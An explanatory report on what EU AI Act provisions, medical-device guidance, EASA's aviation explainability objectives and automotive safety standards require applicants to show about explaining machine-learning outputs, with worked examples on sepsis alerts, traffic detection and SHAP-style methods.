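As an extra safeguard, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. The two people may use an explanation of the system's output, but they must verify the identification whether or not one exists.

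### What goes into the technical file

The provider must also prepare technical documentation for the people who check compliance. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its contents, which include the system's purpose, version and interaction with other hardware and software. They also include where the training data came from and how they were labelled and cleaned.

Point 2(e), in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is the most relevant to XAI. The provider must assess which human oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures that would help deployers interpret its outputs. Because the duty is to assess what is needed, a provider could conclude that the sepsis software needs only a calibrated score and a chart of the patient's recent measurements, but it would have to document its reasoning, which an assessor could challenge. A provider that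 chooses SHAP should also record what a nurse is supposed to do with the SHAP values.

### What an affected person can demand

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer of an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

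The right excludes the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure. It doesn't apply where other laws make exceptions or where EU law already provides the same right. It also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk solely because they are part of an Annex I product, so a patient could not use Article 86 to ask about the sepsis score unless the score's use also appeared in Annex III.

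Article 86 requires an explanation of an organisation's decision, which is broader than a model's output. Suppose a bank refuses a loan. It might explain that a model scored the application at 430, that staff review every score below 500, and that the reviewer refused because of existing debts. The bank could write this without an explanation method. But if staff had simply followed the score, the main elements of the decision would lie inside the model, and the bank would need either a readable model or some explanation of the unreadable one. Article 86 therefore comes closer than the other provisions to requiring an explanation method in practice, though it doesn't name one.

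The bank must give the explanation, but it depends on the provider that built the model, and the provider's duty to describe any explanation capability applies only "where applicable". A bank that buys a scoring system would be wise to settle in the contract what the provider will supply for explanations.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. That affects the choice of method. A counterfactual such as "you would have qualified with €3,000 less debt" helps someone reapply, but it won't reveal that the bank had the wrong employment record.

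| Provision | Who must understand | What they must understand | Does it require an explanation method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Deployer | What an output means, how to use it, and the system's limits | No; explanation capabilities appear "where applicable" |
| Article 14 | People assigned to oversight | Capacities, limits, anomalies and outputs | No; interpretation tools are an example |
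| Annex IV | Whoever checks the documentation | Which measures deployers need to interpret outputs | No; the provider must assess the need |
| Article 86 | Affected person | The AI system's role and the main elements of a decision | No, but a deployer may need one if the model in effect decides |

### Who checks the provider's work

Many high-risk systems never come before an independent assessor. The Act has two basic assessment procedures. Under internal control, the provider checks its own compliance. Under the other, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products under EU law.

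The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows which of these procedures applies to each type of system. It still has the wording from before the 2026 amendments, so applicants should check it against the amended regulation. Under that wording, providers of Annex III systems other than biometric ones use internal control. No outside body therefore has to review a credit-scoring model's explanations before a bank starts using the model. The Commission can later extend assessment by notified bodies to these systems.

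Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they need a notified body. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request, and common specifications are a substitute the Commission can issue.

For medical devices and other products under Section A of Annex I, the AI requirements become part of the assessment that the product law already requires. The notified body that examines the sepsis software as a medical device could also examine whether nurses can interpret its score. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied all the harmonised standards. The manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

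A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, changes the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

### Dates and missing standards

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The *Article 13* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an independent site about the Act, gives the same two dates for the transparency duty.

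It is less clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies, because the article is in a later chapter on remedies. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, has no separate entry for it. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, so deployers may need legal advice on whether Article 86 already binds them.

One reason for the delay was that the standards weren't ready. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. A provider who conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A standard has this effect only after it passes a Commission review, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal.

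By late October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the AI Act had been published, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. The Commission announced its publication on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A provider can use it to organise its work, but still has no harmonised standard that defines sufficient transparency or adequate oversight.

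Standards on those subjects are on the way, under the general title "AI trustworthiness framework", but their structure has kept changing. In December 2025, the Spanish AI supervisory agency still referred to a single part on logging, transparency and human oversight in AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025). By March 2026, the Serbian standards institute ISS (2026) had registered a Part 3 that combined transparency with oversight. The present division has three parts:

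- **Part 1, logging.** CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for public enquiry in May 2026.
- **Part 2, transparency.** StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector.
- **Part 3, human oversight.** The German standards body DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

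Judging by its table of contents, Part 3 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has little room for guidance on when to use SHAP, counterfactuals or a readable model. Clause 5.6, which covers the interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools, takes up about a page of a document of roughly 30 pages. It has one subclause on support for the people assigned to oversight and another on their training material. A separate subclause covers testing for automation bias, so providers may have to test how people respond to the system as well as what it displays.

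The standards could now be published quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, that they can publish an AI standard without the usual formal vote if its public enquiry has a positive outcome. They would then address the comments from the enquiry in the next version, so an applicant who builds an explanation function around the first version should expect changes.

### Information about a device and explanation of one output

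Medical regulators outside the EU emphasise information about the device as a whole. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guiding principles called Good Machine Learning Practice. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) identifies two as especially relevant to explanation. Principle 7 concerns how well the human and the AI perform as a team, and Principle 9 transparency and information for users. Other principles cover representative data, separate training and test sets, and monitoring after release.

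The three regulators added principles on transparency in 2024. These call for communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning the basis for an output. Explainability is the degree to which that logic can be explained in a way people understand. In draft guidance on AI-enabled device software from January 2025, the FDA also asks manufacturers to disclose the model's inputs and outputs, its performance and its known limitations. In the same month, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued principles for good machine learning practice.

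The distinction matters in patient care. Suppose the company tested the sepsis software on 5,000 adults, of whom 400 developed sepsis. The software raised an alarm for 340 of them and for 920 of the 4,600 who did not develop it, so 340 of the 1,260 alarms, or 27%, were correct. These figures provide transparency about the device, and they are the same for every patient.

An explanation of a single output might show the nurse that the alarm for the patient in bed 12 came mostly from a breathing rate of 28. She can then count the breaths herself to check whether the sensor has slipped. She would need the test results to learn that almost three in four alarms are false, though those results could not show her that the sensor had slipped. A manufacturer who supplies SHAP values for every alarm but no false-alarm figures has left out the information that regulators most clearly ask for.

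### A proposal for NHS safety documents

Neither the AI Act nor the good practice principles specify which explanation a manufacturer should put in which document. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, has proposed the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework to do this for England's National Health Service (NHS).

The proposal builds on two existing NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy them. Both require a documented process for managing clinical risk, including a Clinical Safety Case and a Hazard Log that records each hazard with its controls and evidence. Monitoring continues after deployment. Gigiu notes that the standards don't specify how to provide evidence that an AI model is interpretable.

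Each of the framework's five checkpoints adds a particular kind of explanation to a document that safety staff already keep.

| Checkpoint | Explanation | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard identification | Global: SHAP summary plots, rankings of features, bias checks | Hazard Log |
| 2. Validation and verification | Local: SHAP or LIME for individual cases, sensitivity and counterfactual checks | Clinical Risk Management File or Clinical Safety Case |
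| 3. Clinical evaluation | For clinicians: saliency maps, links from an output to its sources, human factors review | Clinical Evaluation Report |
| 4. Risk control | Summary of the earlier findings, with tables linking them to safety arguments | Clinical Safety Case |
| 5. Monitoring after release | Repeated explanations, compared over time | Post-Market Surveillance Plan and reports |

The second row lists two documents because Gigiu's overview table and text put this evidence in different places. A safety officer could resolve this by keeping the detailed results in the file and citing them in the safety case.

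Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated sepsis warning system. A SHAP analysis over many patients shows that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count, and little on lactate and breathing rate. The team records a new hazard, that the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms, and analyses its possible causes and harms. It then augments the training data and retrains the model. The new SHAP results are better balanced, and LIME explanations of individual cases fit medical expectations. The team adds both to the safety case. Clinicians review contrasting examples on a dashboard, and the monitoring plan includes regular checks for changes in feature importance.

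The first step is the most convincing. The SHAP plot gives the team a reason to look for a specific kind of missed patient and is useful even if the suspicion is wrong.

The argument that better-balanced SHAP values count as validation evidence is weaker, because the hazard was missed patients. Suppose a test set contains 200 sepsis patients with unusual symptoms, and the model finds 150 of them both before and after retraining. The SHAP plot may look much better, but the model still misses 50 patients, so the hazard is unchanged. The Hazard Log should therefore record the number of such patients the model misses alongside the explanation. Gigiu's example doesn't include this number, so an applicant who copied it unchanged would lack the most important evidence.

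The fifth checkpoint has a similar problem. Gigiu presents shifts in feature importance as signs that the model's reasoning has changed, but if the manufacturer has frozen the model, its calculation can't have changed. In the linear model for stopping distance, the average size of the SHAP values for load would rise if cars began to carry more varied loads, even though the model's coefficient for load stayed at 10 metres per tonne. A shift in SHAP values is still worth investigating because it can reveal that the hospital now treats different patients, but the monitoring report should give the right cause.

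For large language models, Gigiu proposes linking each output to its source text, visualising attention (the weights a model gives to different words as it processes text) and summarising the model's written reasoning steps. Attention is doubtful safety evidence, and one of the works Gigiu cites for it is listed in the references as "Attention Is Not Explanation". The advice that manufacturers should record the version of each prompt and guardrail is more solid, because changing either can alter the reasons a model gives without changing its apparent accuracy.

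Gigiu acknowledges that SHAP and LIME results can vary with sampling and model configuration. Manufacturers should therefore report how stable the explanations are and link every plot to the exact version of the model and data. Gigiu describes explanations both as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and as core safety evidence. The first description fits the sepsis example better.

Applicants should also check Gigiu's legal references before copying them. Gigiu connects the fifth checkpoint to Articles 61 and 62 of the AI Act, but those numbers come from the Commission's original proposal. In the adopted Act, monitoring after release is in Article 72.

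Nobody has yet tried the framework on a real device. The sepsis system is a simulation, which Gigiu describes in a few paragraphs with no measurements and no separate entry for the fourth checkpoint. Gigiu plans to build a prototype model next and suggests a pilot in the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA and the NHS test ways of regulating medical AI. Early uses would involve lower-risk tools, such as those for clinical documentation. The most useful pilot would give two groups of safety officers the same model and test results, give only one group the explanations, and count how many real hazards each group finds.

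## What must an applicant for aviation approval show?

Aviation law requires aircraft makers to get approval for their designs, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies those designs in the European Union. EASA gives more detail than the medical regulators do about what an applicant should explain about a trained model.

EASA's main document on the subject is a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. In the second issue, from March 2024, EASA sets numbered objectives and, for many of them, describes an "anticipated means of compliance", a method it expects to accept for meeting the objective. Nineteen of the objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19, concern explainability. The concept paper isn't law, and EASA warns that following it doesn't guarantee approval. But EASA already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through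 special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features that existing rules don't cover, so the guidance can become binding on an individual applicant.

EASA developed some of these ideas with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a joint project that ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Its use case is a neural network that spots other aircraft in camera images. According to Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, traffic detection may also be among the first uses of AI to win approval, after runway-overrun alerting.

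### Authority, criticality and audience

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system supports a person who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it fully and can override it. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or plays no part. The 2024 objectives cover only Levels 1 and 2.

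EASA also restricts applications by how critical the AI is to safety. Aviation engineers give each item an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, EASA will at first accept only applications whose AI part contains no item at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only level D. EASA set these limits because operating experience is limited and there are no agreed ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. Better explanations don't exempt an applicant from them.

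EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. EASA says engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need development and post-operations explainability, which means detailed insight into the model. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users need operational explainability, which means information that fits their current task. After a near-collision, for example, an investigator may spend weeks going through the traffic detector's outputs frame by frame, while the pilot had only a few seconds to respond to them.

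### Why learning assurance comes first

Aviation software normally wins approval through development assurance. Engineers write requirements, derive the code from them and show that each piece of code traces back to a requirement. The main difficulty with a trained neural network is that no requirement accounts for the value of any particular weight, which breaks this chain. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes the EASA–Daedalean report, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". A network with frozen weights normally returns the same output for the same input, so the paper goes too far when it also treats neural networks as failing that assumption.

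EASA's answer is learning assurance. It covers all the planned and systematic activities that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The result should be a model that meets its requirements, performs well on new data and is robust. An earlier EASA–Daedalean project, which ended in March 2020, arranged these activities in a W-shaped process, adapted from the V-shaped one for ordinary software. For the traffic detector it might run as follows, with invented figures:

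1. Engineers write the requirements, for instance that the network must detect 95% of aircraft within 2 km in daylight.
2. They collect and label pictures that represent those conditions.
3. They choose the metrics, the candidate network designs and the training set-up.
4. They train the candidates and pick the best, without using the test pictures.
5. They evaluate the chosen model on the test pictures and study its failures.
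6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
7. They check that the converted version, called the inference model, is still accurate and runs fast enough.
8. They verify independently that the team used the right data correctly throughout.
9. They verify the requirements for the complete system.

The team could carry out all nine steps without an explanation method, although one might help them study the failures. EASA calls explainability "impractical" without the confidence that learning assurance provides.

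An assessor needs a representative test set to learn how often the network misses aircraft. Suppose an applicant instead submitted 500 heat maps of successful detections, each brightest on the detected aircraft. The maps would look the same whether the network missed 1% of aircraft or 20%, because they would cover only aircraft the network had found.

EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a complex model transparent enough, so it expects explanation methods to support learning assurance in turn. The two can support each other without circularity because test results are evidence for the claim about performance, while explanations help the team find faults to repair, as with the pedestrian detector.

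Where neither is enough, EASA has a separate category for mitigating the remaining risk. For example, the maker of the traffic detector might keep a conventional warning system that relies on the other aircraft's transponder.

### Stakeholders, needs and methods: EXP-01 to EXP-03

Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life. The list includes their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, with any assumptions about their training. Under EXP-02, the applicant states what each of these groups needs. EASA expects the explanations to support at least three goals:

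- **Strengthening the link between input and output.** An engineer might check that a detection comes from the pixels of the other aircraft and not from a smudge on the lens.
- **Detecting residual bias in the trained model or the inference model.** The network might find white airliners more reliably than dark helicopters.
- **Absence of unintended behaviours.** The network should not, for instance, report birds as aircraft.

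The last goal is much harder than the others, because an explanation can expose an unintended behaviour but can't show that there are none. EASA asks only that explanations "support" this goal, so the applicant should expect most of the evidence to come from testing and monitoring.

The mention of the inference model is also easy to overlook, but it matters because engineers often compress a network to make it run fast enough on board, for example by rounding its weights. A heat map of the original network doesn't necessarily describe the compressed one. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after this change, and the same should apply to explanations. The applicant can compute them on the inference model or show that the two versions agree.

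Under EXP-03, the applicant identifies and documents the methods that meet the stated needs. EASA distinguishes methods that explain the whole model from those that explain a single output. Its examples come from its report with Daedalean.

| What it explains | Method | What an engineer would see for the traffic detector |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Filter visualisation | Patterns that the network's filters pick out, such as edges or wing shapes |
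| The model | Maximally activating inputs | The pictures that excite a particular unit most |
| The model | Generative methods | Artificial pictures that reveal what the network has learned to look for |
| One output | Local approximation | A simple model, such as LIME's, fitted around one detection |
| One output | Activation visualisation | Which parts of the network respond to one picture |
| One output | Saliency map | Which pixels influenced one detection |

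EASA calls this list illustrative because the methods apply mainly to convolutional networks, a common type of neural network for images. The concept paper also covers models that predict aircraft climb and descent rates, and an applicant with that kind of model would have to find methods outside this list.

The list is not an independent endorsement either, because EASA staff co-wrote the report with a company that hoped to certify its own product, while the agency was drafting its first guidance. Cima and colleagues were more cautious about the methods than you might assume from the list. They set out to identify gaps in learning assurance that explanation techniques could fill, "if any".

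EXP-03 also gives no criterion for deciding whether a method describes the model correctly. Tests for this exist, but the applicant chooses which to use. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds a similar gap in learning assurance, where EASA sets objectives but no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for achieving them.

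A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that people can depend on it) when an organisation fully and independently verifies the tool's output. When the organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Explanation software may not count as an AI-based tool, but the same reasoning applies. An applicant who submits a heat map as evidence, and not just as a prompt for further tests, should first show that the software that produced it is dependable.

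### Confidence, monitoring and recording: EXP-04 to EXP-09

The next six objectives have little to do with SHAP or heat maps. Under EXP-04, the system should report a confidence level for its output, based on actual measurements or on a quantified uncertainty. Like the sepsis score, this figure has to match the real frequencies. If the traffic detector reports 90% confidence for each of 1,000 detections, about 900 should be real aircraft.

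EXP-05 concerns inputs. The applicant has to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the model's performance is guaranteed. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay inside that domain, and EASA wants the monitor to cover both the range and the distribution of the inputs.

Range alone is not enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose the traffic detector misses 10% of aircraft that appear close to the sun and 2% of all others. If 5% of the aircraft in the test pictures were close to the sun, the overall miss rate was 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%. If the share on a westbound evening route were 60%, the miss rate would be 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%, nearly three times as high, even though the test set contained every kind of picture found on that route. A monitor needs many pictures to detect such a shift, so it can't warn the crew about the first one.

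Under EXP-06, the system monitors whether its outputs stay within specified performance boundaries. For example, the traffic detector could flag a target that seems to jump 5 km between two frames. Under EXP-07, the system monitors whether its confidence stays at the specified level. Under EXP-08, the recorded data include the results of all this monitoring.

EXP-09 covers data recording, which EASA intends for three uses: the operator's monitoring of safe use, the applicant's continuing safety assessment, and official accident investigation. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself. The data should allow investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and to see when communication between the crew and the system got worse. For accident investigation, an airborne system needs memory that survives a crash. The recorder can be a separate device,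 which EASA often prefers.

These records may be more useful to an investigator than explanations computed in flight. With the recorded inputs and the exact model version, the investigator can use the best explanation method available at the time of the investigation, instead of relying on a stored heat map made with a method the applicant chose years earlier.

### What pilots and controllers should receive: EXP-10 to EXP-19

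Under EXP-10, the applicant first identifies what explanation the end user needs for each output that matters to a task. EASA then breaks operational explainability into five attributes that applicants and assessors can check. Suppose the traffic detector has an extra function that recommends an avoiding turn.

**Understandability** (EXP-11) means the explanation is clear and unambiguous. The pilot should perceive it correctly, understand it in the context of the task and be able to act on it.

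**Relevance** (EXP-12) means that the pilot can use the explanation to judge whether the recommendation is appropriate. EASA suggests that the explanation could include the goal of the action, the assumptions behind the training, the factors the system weighed, any trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. For example, "Turn right, traffic ahead, camera only" contains a goal, a reason and a source. From "camera only", the pilot knows that no transponder signal has confirmed the other aircraft.

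**Level of abstraction** (EXP-13 and EXP-14) is the amount of detail in an explanation. A novice may need more than an expert, and someone under time pressure needs less. Users should be able to adjust the detail where the system allows customisation. EASA also suggests that a user who trusts the system might accept less detail. Applicants should be careful with this advice, since a pilot who trusts the system too much most needs a reason to check it.

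**Timeliness** (EXP-15 and EXP-16) covers when the explanation arrives and whether the user can ask for more. If a system can lower the undercarriage, EASA wants the crew informed beforehand, because lowering it changes how the aircraft performs. In a time-critical situation, an explanation may not help in real time and can come afterwards. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn in training before the flight that lets them work out for themselves why the system did something. For a sudden traffic warning, this may be the only explanation a pilot has time to use.

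For **validity** (EXP-17), the applicant should ensure that the specified explanation is valid for each relevant output. EASA states this in one sentence and attaches no anticipated means of compliance, although it provides one for each of the preceding attributes. This is the weakest point in the set, because an explanation could be clear, relevant, brief and timely and still misdescribe the model.

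The last two objectives concern how people in the cockpit or control room use the monitors' output. Training and instructions should include procedures for responding when a monitor reports a problem (EXP-18), and users should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them (EXP-19). A message that the traffic detector is unreliable in low sun would satisfy EXP-19 without any insight into the network.

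EASA recognises that explanations can lower trust in a system as well as raise it. If an explanation warns of a malfunction, trust should fall. Experience, training and the system's reliability also affect how far people trust it.

### How the need changes with the AI level

The need for operational explanations grows as the system takes on more authority, until no human is involved who could read them. EASA anticipates a need for them at Level 3, although the 2024 paper sets no objectives for that level.

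| AI level | EASA's example | Explanation needed in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Enhanced visual traffic detection on the flight deck | No change from existing systems |
| 1B: assistance with decisions | Assistant that proposes the best diversion | Enough to support the user's own decision |
| 2A: cooperation | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for the approach | Enough to cooperate under a fixed division of tasks |
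| 2B: collaboration | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue towards a shared goal |
| 3A: system acts, human can override | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B: no human involved | Fully autonomous flight | None, as there is no end user |

The same Daedalean network, with the same heat maps, could fall under different EASA levels depending on how it was used. If it only marked other aircraft on a display, it would match EASA's example of Level 1A, and the pilot would need no new kind of explanation. If it recommended an avoiding turn, it would move to Level 1B, and the operational attributes would become relevant. If it flew the turn under the pilot's oversight, it would reach Level 2.

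EASA expects the objectives for engineers and investigators to apply at every level, with their strictness depending mainly on criticality. An applicant therefore can't avoid these objectives by keeping a person in charge.

For Level 1A, EASA relies on existing rules for interface design, which works better for cockpits than for air traffic management. Large aeroplanes must already meet CS 25.1302, a certification specification that aims to prevent crew errors caused by flight deck design. EASA acknowledges that European air traffic management has no equivalent human factors requirement for equipment, and it points applicants to existing assessment methods instead. A controller's display could therefore need no new explanation because EASA's scheme assumes that existing requirements cover it, even though there are none.

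### From concept paper to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a step towards formal rules. EASA says it contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the agency as aiming to prepare for future requirements on AI-based assistance (Level 1 in the concept paper) and human-AI teaming (Level 2).

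The main change is that the concept paper helps applicants prepare, whereas the NPA is a draft regulatory text with a common framework for all sectors of aviation. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the framework still classifies systems by their authority and uses safety impact as an additional criterion. A second NPA will connect the framework to existing aviation regulations. The EASA terms of reference for this work list many regulations that could change, including those on aircrew, controller licensing, drones and aerodromes.

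None of this binds applicants yet. Comments on the first NPA closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The agency's current phase of AI work runs from 2024 to 2027, according to Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. For now, an applicant should agree with EASA early in a project on which objectives apply and record which issue of the concept paper they come from.

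In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for ten weeks of comments, which ended on 12 August. It adds Level 3 and two more types of AI. Symbolic AI reasons from an explicit base of knowledge, and in reinforcement learning a model learns by trial and error. Researchers already build reinforcement learning models for air traffic control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes a support system for guiding en-route traffic that includes a layer of explanations for the controller.

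An unofficial blog summary of the draft's opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA has kept the division between operational and development explainability. It also describes several changes that affect what an applicant would have to show:

- A new Level 0 covers systems that gather and analyse information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
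- The declared operating conditions become a "proxy" for traceability. An applicant who can't trace an output to a requirement would show that the output occurred inside the conditions for which the team had assured the model. This would put more weight on input monitoring of the kind in EXP-05.
- At Level 3, a remote person may step in only after an alert, or an independent oversight system may take over the watching. The remote person would need an explanation that works without any prior awareness of the situation.
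- A system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its risk would otherwise require, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

The last of these would be a notable relaxation, because EASA's 2024 issue ruled out any reduction of assurance level for items within the AI part of a system. If the proposal is adopted, evidence of a net safety benefit could lower the demands on an applicant, which no explanation can do under the current paper.

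### The FAA and the joint industry standard

According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) roadmap for AI safety assurance instead separates learned AI, which finishes training before deployment, from learning AI, which continues to adapt in operation. Learning AI needs additional oversight through runtime monitoring and continued safety evaluation.

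An applicant can combine the two schemes, using EASA's levels to identify who will need an explanation in operation and the FAA's distinction to judge how long that explanation stays valid. If Daedalean's network stays frozen after approval, a heat map from the certification file still describes the network in use. If the network learned from each flight, the heat map could be out of date after the first update, and the applicant would need a way to repeat the analysis.

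Manufacturers and regulators are also working on a common standard, which the engineering society SAE will publish as ARP6983 and the European body EUROCAE as ED-324. EASA plans to use such industry standards to complete its means of compliance. In June 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* described ED-324 as still in development, with a target of December 2026.

Applicants would be unwise to expect quick answers about explanation methods. MLEAP, EASA's main research project on approving machine learning, studied how well models generalise, how complete and representative their data are, and how robust they are, all of which belong to learning assurance. An applicant who reaches EXP-17 today still has to propose a test of validity and persuade EASA to accept it.

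## Which methods can supply the evidence that road-safety standards demand?

Car makers have no counterpart to EASA's numbered objectives on explainability. The documents they follow describe the safety evidence an applicant needs but rarely name an explanation method. An engineer therefore has to work out what kind of information a clause requires, then find a method that produces it.

### What three documents require applicants to explain

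ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, which ISO 26262 leaves out. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in a specification or limits on performance. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that exposes such an insufficiency. If the pedestrian detector relies on reflective strips, that reliance is the insufficiency, and a person in clothes without strips at dusk is a triggering condition.

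The applicant has to identify potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions, evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones. ISO's examples of suitable measures include injecting potential triggering conditions into tests and monitoring incidents in the field.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. This publicly available specification ranks below a full international standard. It gives applicants a "causal model" of where an AI system's functional insufficiencies come from, which they use to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce risk. Priyadershi and colleagues quote the central clause, 6.7.1, in which a triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency, the AI component makes an error, and the error can spread through the AI system. Clause 13 requires a safety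 analysis that identifies these errors, faults and insufficiencies.

ISO sets no detailed requirements for the product or the process, because the uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes fast. The August 2024 draft does list heat maps ("attention or saliency maps") in an informative annex, as one of several optional measures during training.

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), describes how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages, from scoping to deployment. Each stage has a reusable argument pattern. The process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake.

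Under AMLAS, a model's safety requirements must always cover performance and robustness. Interpretability becomes a safety requirement only if the applicant clearly links it to a safety outcome, and experts may then have to evaluate the explanations. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an eye-disease system that draws a map of the retina as a step towards a diagnosis. Testers could show clinicians the maps without the diagnoses to check whether the maps are clear enough to interpret.

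An applicant who follows all three documents must therefore explain how the system could fail and what would trigger the failure, but must explain the model's ordinary outputs only in particular cases. Both ISO documents may change. BSI's page for *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) lists ISO 21448 as under review, and ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026.

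### Nineteen criteria for six kinds of output

Even an accurate method can be unsuitable for this task. SHAP assigns a number to each feature, but it does not show a chain of cause and effect, such as fog leading to an overlooked car and then to late braking. More accurate SHAP values would not add those causal links. Priyadershi and colleagues call this mismatch the "evidence-type gap" and have developed a rubric to find where it occurs.

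They searched AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 for clauses that explicitly or implicitly call for explanatory evidence. From these they wrote 19 criteria and assigned them to seven stages of the safety life cycle. For instance, the chain in clause 6.7.1 became criterion H1, which requires the output to contain a directed causal path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. The other criteria for hazard identification are a quantified effect size (H2), control of confounding (H3) and a list of triggering conditions (H4).

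They then scored six classes of method on every criterion. A method satisfies a criterion (2 points) if its type of output inherently contains what the criterion requires, partially satisfies it (1 point) if the output implies this without guaranteeing it, and otherwise fails (0 points). On H1, a structural causal model gets 2 points because its graph is directed by definition, a counterfactual explanation gets 1 because it covers one path at a time, and SHAP gets 0.

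| Method class | What it returns | Satisfies | Partial | Fails | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Directed graph with equations | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | Path from an effect back to its causes | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Changed input that changes the output | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | Written action, target and reason | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
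| SHAP | Ranked list of features | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | Heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

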